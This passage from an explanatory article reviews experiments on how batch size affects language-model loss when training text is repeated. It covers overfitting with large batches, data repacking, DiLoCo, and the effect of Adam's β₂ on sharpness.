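In all three columns, the loss is lowest at a batch of 64 sequences, or about 262,000 tokens, and rises on either side. For the largest model, a batch of 512 raised the loss by 0.147, lowering the typical probability it gave to the correct next token by about 14 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain this pattern, because when Min repeated some of these runs on three separately drawn sets of a billion tokens, the losses had a standard deviation of at most 0.0032, and 64 sequences did best each time.

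Min estimates that tuning the batch size helped about as much as doubling the amount of distinct text. However, the 1.5-billion-weight model needed a longer run to benefit from a smaller batch. With time for only 8,000 steps, it did best with a larger batch spread over 64 processors, but with time for 32,000, it did better with a smaller batch on 16 processors.

### Undertraining first, overfitting later

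The largest model's validation losses at different epochs help explain the penalty for large batches. Min tuned the step size and weight decay separately for each entry.

| Epochs | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.420 | 3.397 | 4.000 |
| 2 | 3.260 | 3.230 | 3.469 |
| 4 | 3.147 | 3.108 | 3.224 |
| 8 | 3.066 | 3.029 | 3.124 |
| 12 | 3.034 | 2.996 | 3.198 |

The difference in validation loss between batches of 512 and 64 sequences shrinks from 0.603 after one epoch to 0.095 after eight, then grows to 0.202 after twelve. At first the large-batch model is behind because it takes only 477 steps per epoch, compared with 3,815 for the small-batch model. Later, its training loss falls below the small-batch model's, but its validation loss stays higher and eventually rises. Undertraining cannot explain why a model that fits its training text better does worse on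 new text, so Min attributes the later difference to overfitting.

Undertraining may still contribute to the 0.147 difference between the best results. The best large-batch run had taken about 3,800 steps, and the best run with batches of 64 sequences had taken about 76,000. More epochs of large-batch training might have closed the gap, but overfitting ruled them out, much as it did in click prediction.

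On the small-batch side of the U, batches of 16 and 64 had about the same training loss early on, but the batch of 16 later reached a lower training loss and a higher validation loss. Min concludes that the additional steps led to overfitting. This does not fit easily with any simple account in which noise prevents overfitting, since the smallest batch has the noisiest gradients.

Adam's settings are another possible explanation for the rise in loss below 64 sequences. Min kept β₂ at 0.95 for every batch size, as in the single-pass experiment whose U-shape disappeared. The half-life of Adam's running average of squared gradients was therefore about 28 million tokens with 512 sequences, 3.5 million with 64 and 0.9 million with 16. The tuned step sizes for 16 and 64 sequences were 0.0005 and 0.001. By the square-root rule commonly used for Adam, these give about the same amount of noise, so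 the shorter half-life could account for some of the difference in loss. The weight decay also differed. The rise below 64 sequences is therefore less certain than the rise above it.

### Reshuffled and repacked text

The penalty for large batches also depends on how the text is repeated. Training software joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences, here of 4,096 tokens. Min compared three ways of preparing the data for each new epoch. The first kept the same sequences in the same batches, the second shuffled the sequences into new batches, and the third shuffled the documents and packed them into new sequences. Repacking puts a passage next to different documents and cuts it at different points, so its context changes.

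The model in the last row of the table also used the same token embeddings for input and output, and weight decay applied to those embeddings too.

| Text in each epoch | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same batches | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
| Reshuffled sequences | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
| Repacked documents | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |
| Repacked, with embedding changes | 2.946 | 3.030 | 0.084 |

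The difference shrinks by more than half between the first row and the last. Data augmentation similarly helped the large batches most in the image networks of 2016. With repacking, the large-batch model also did best after 24 epochs instead of 8, so it could take three times as many steps before overfitting. With all the changes, the best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128 sequences.

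### Noise as an explanation

Min suggests that gradient noise from small batches "likely" acts as implicit regularisation, an inference from measurements of training and validation loss. This explanation is consistent with the overfitting at large batch sizes and with the finding that other forms of regularisation reduced the advantage of small batches. But changing the batch size also changed the number of steps and the memory of Adam's averages, and Min did not vary the noise separately in the main comparison.

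Adding the noise back to large-batch training would be a better test. Min tried this in several ways, without clear success. Adding structured noise to the gradients caused repeated spikes and made training unstable. Shrinking the batch during the run did not improve the trade-off between training time and loss, and neither did training several copies of the model separately and merging their weights.

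The most promising method was DiLoCo, in which several workers each take 32 steps on their own smaller batches before combining their changes. At 1,907 steps it had a validation loss of 3.217, compared with 3.226 for ordinary training with the same total batch of 1,024 sequences. At 5,722 steps it was slightly worse (3.128 instead of 3.122), and ordinary training with a batch of 512 reached 3.091. However, DiLoCo raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, by about 1.7 to 3.1 points over the better ordinary run with the same number of steps. These failures leave regularization by noise without direct support as an explanation, but they do not rule it out, since random noise was also a poor substitute for mini-batch noise in full-batch image training.

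Min did not measure sharpness either. The results show that large batches can overfit repeated text, but not whether the overfitted models were in sharper minima.

### Sharpness and Adam's memory

*The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* measures sharpness in language models with a version of Keskar and colleagues' box measure whose box does not grow with the weights. For a small box, the rise in loss is roughly proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

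In full-batch training, Adam behaves as if the loss contained this sum multiplied by a number proportional to

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂),

where β₁ controls Adam's running average of the gradients themselves, as β₂ does for their squares. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the expression is 9 − 19 = −10. A negative value means that Adam is drawn towards sharper regions. With β₂ = 0.999 the value is −990, so a longer memory makes this pull much stronger.

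Mini-batch noise adds a term proportional to the gradient noise scale divided by the batch size. When the batch is smaller than about twice the noise scale, this term reverses the effect of β₂, so a longer memory favors flatter regions. The derivation replaces the noise in individual weights with one average, so it predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

The researchers tested this on a model with about 55 million weights, trained on the small WikiText-2 dataset until it overfitted. Raising β₂ mostly improved validation loss with batches of 64 and mostly worsened it with batches of 4,096. The effect of β₂ on sharpness also reversed, as predicted. They saw the same reversal in a model with 280 million weights after a single pass over 25 billion tokens, using batches of 64 and 1,024. Batch size can therefore influence sharpness even when there is almost no overfitting.

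These experiments varied β₂ at each batch size and did not directly compare the sharpness of small-batch and large-batch solutions. They still add to the doubts about the left side of Min's curve. If a batch of 16 was below the threshold, a higher β₂ would have favored flatter solutions and might have reduced the overfitting.

### How scarce the text is

The experiments with repeated text tested the effect of scarce data. Ordinary text also contains rare words, which a model trained with large batches can learn slowly even without overfitting. Min did not vary how rare the words were.

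Min varied the amount of distinct text and found that the best batch size grew with it. According to a curve fitted to 12 combinations of model size and dataset, ten times less text makes the best batch about 2.3 times smaller. This could mean that scarcity makes large batches more harmful, but shorter training could also produce such a shift without any overfitting. Merrill and colleagues cite earlier work in which the critical batch size for training from scratch grows with the square root of the amount of text, which would make it 3.2 times smaller for ten times less text.

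The comparison by Vyas and colleagues is more direct, because they changed only whether the text repeated. Small batches had an advantage only when it did. But they did not retune the step size for each batch size, so better tuning might remove part of that advantage.

Neither study comes near full-batch training. Min's batch of 512 sequences contains about 0.2 per cent of the billion tokens, and the best batch is an eighth of that size.
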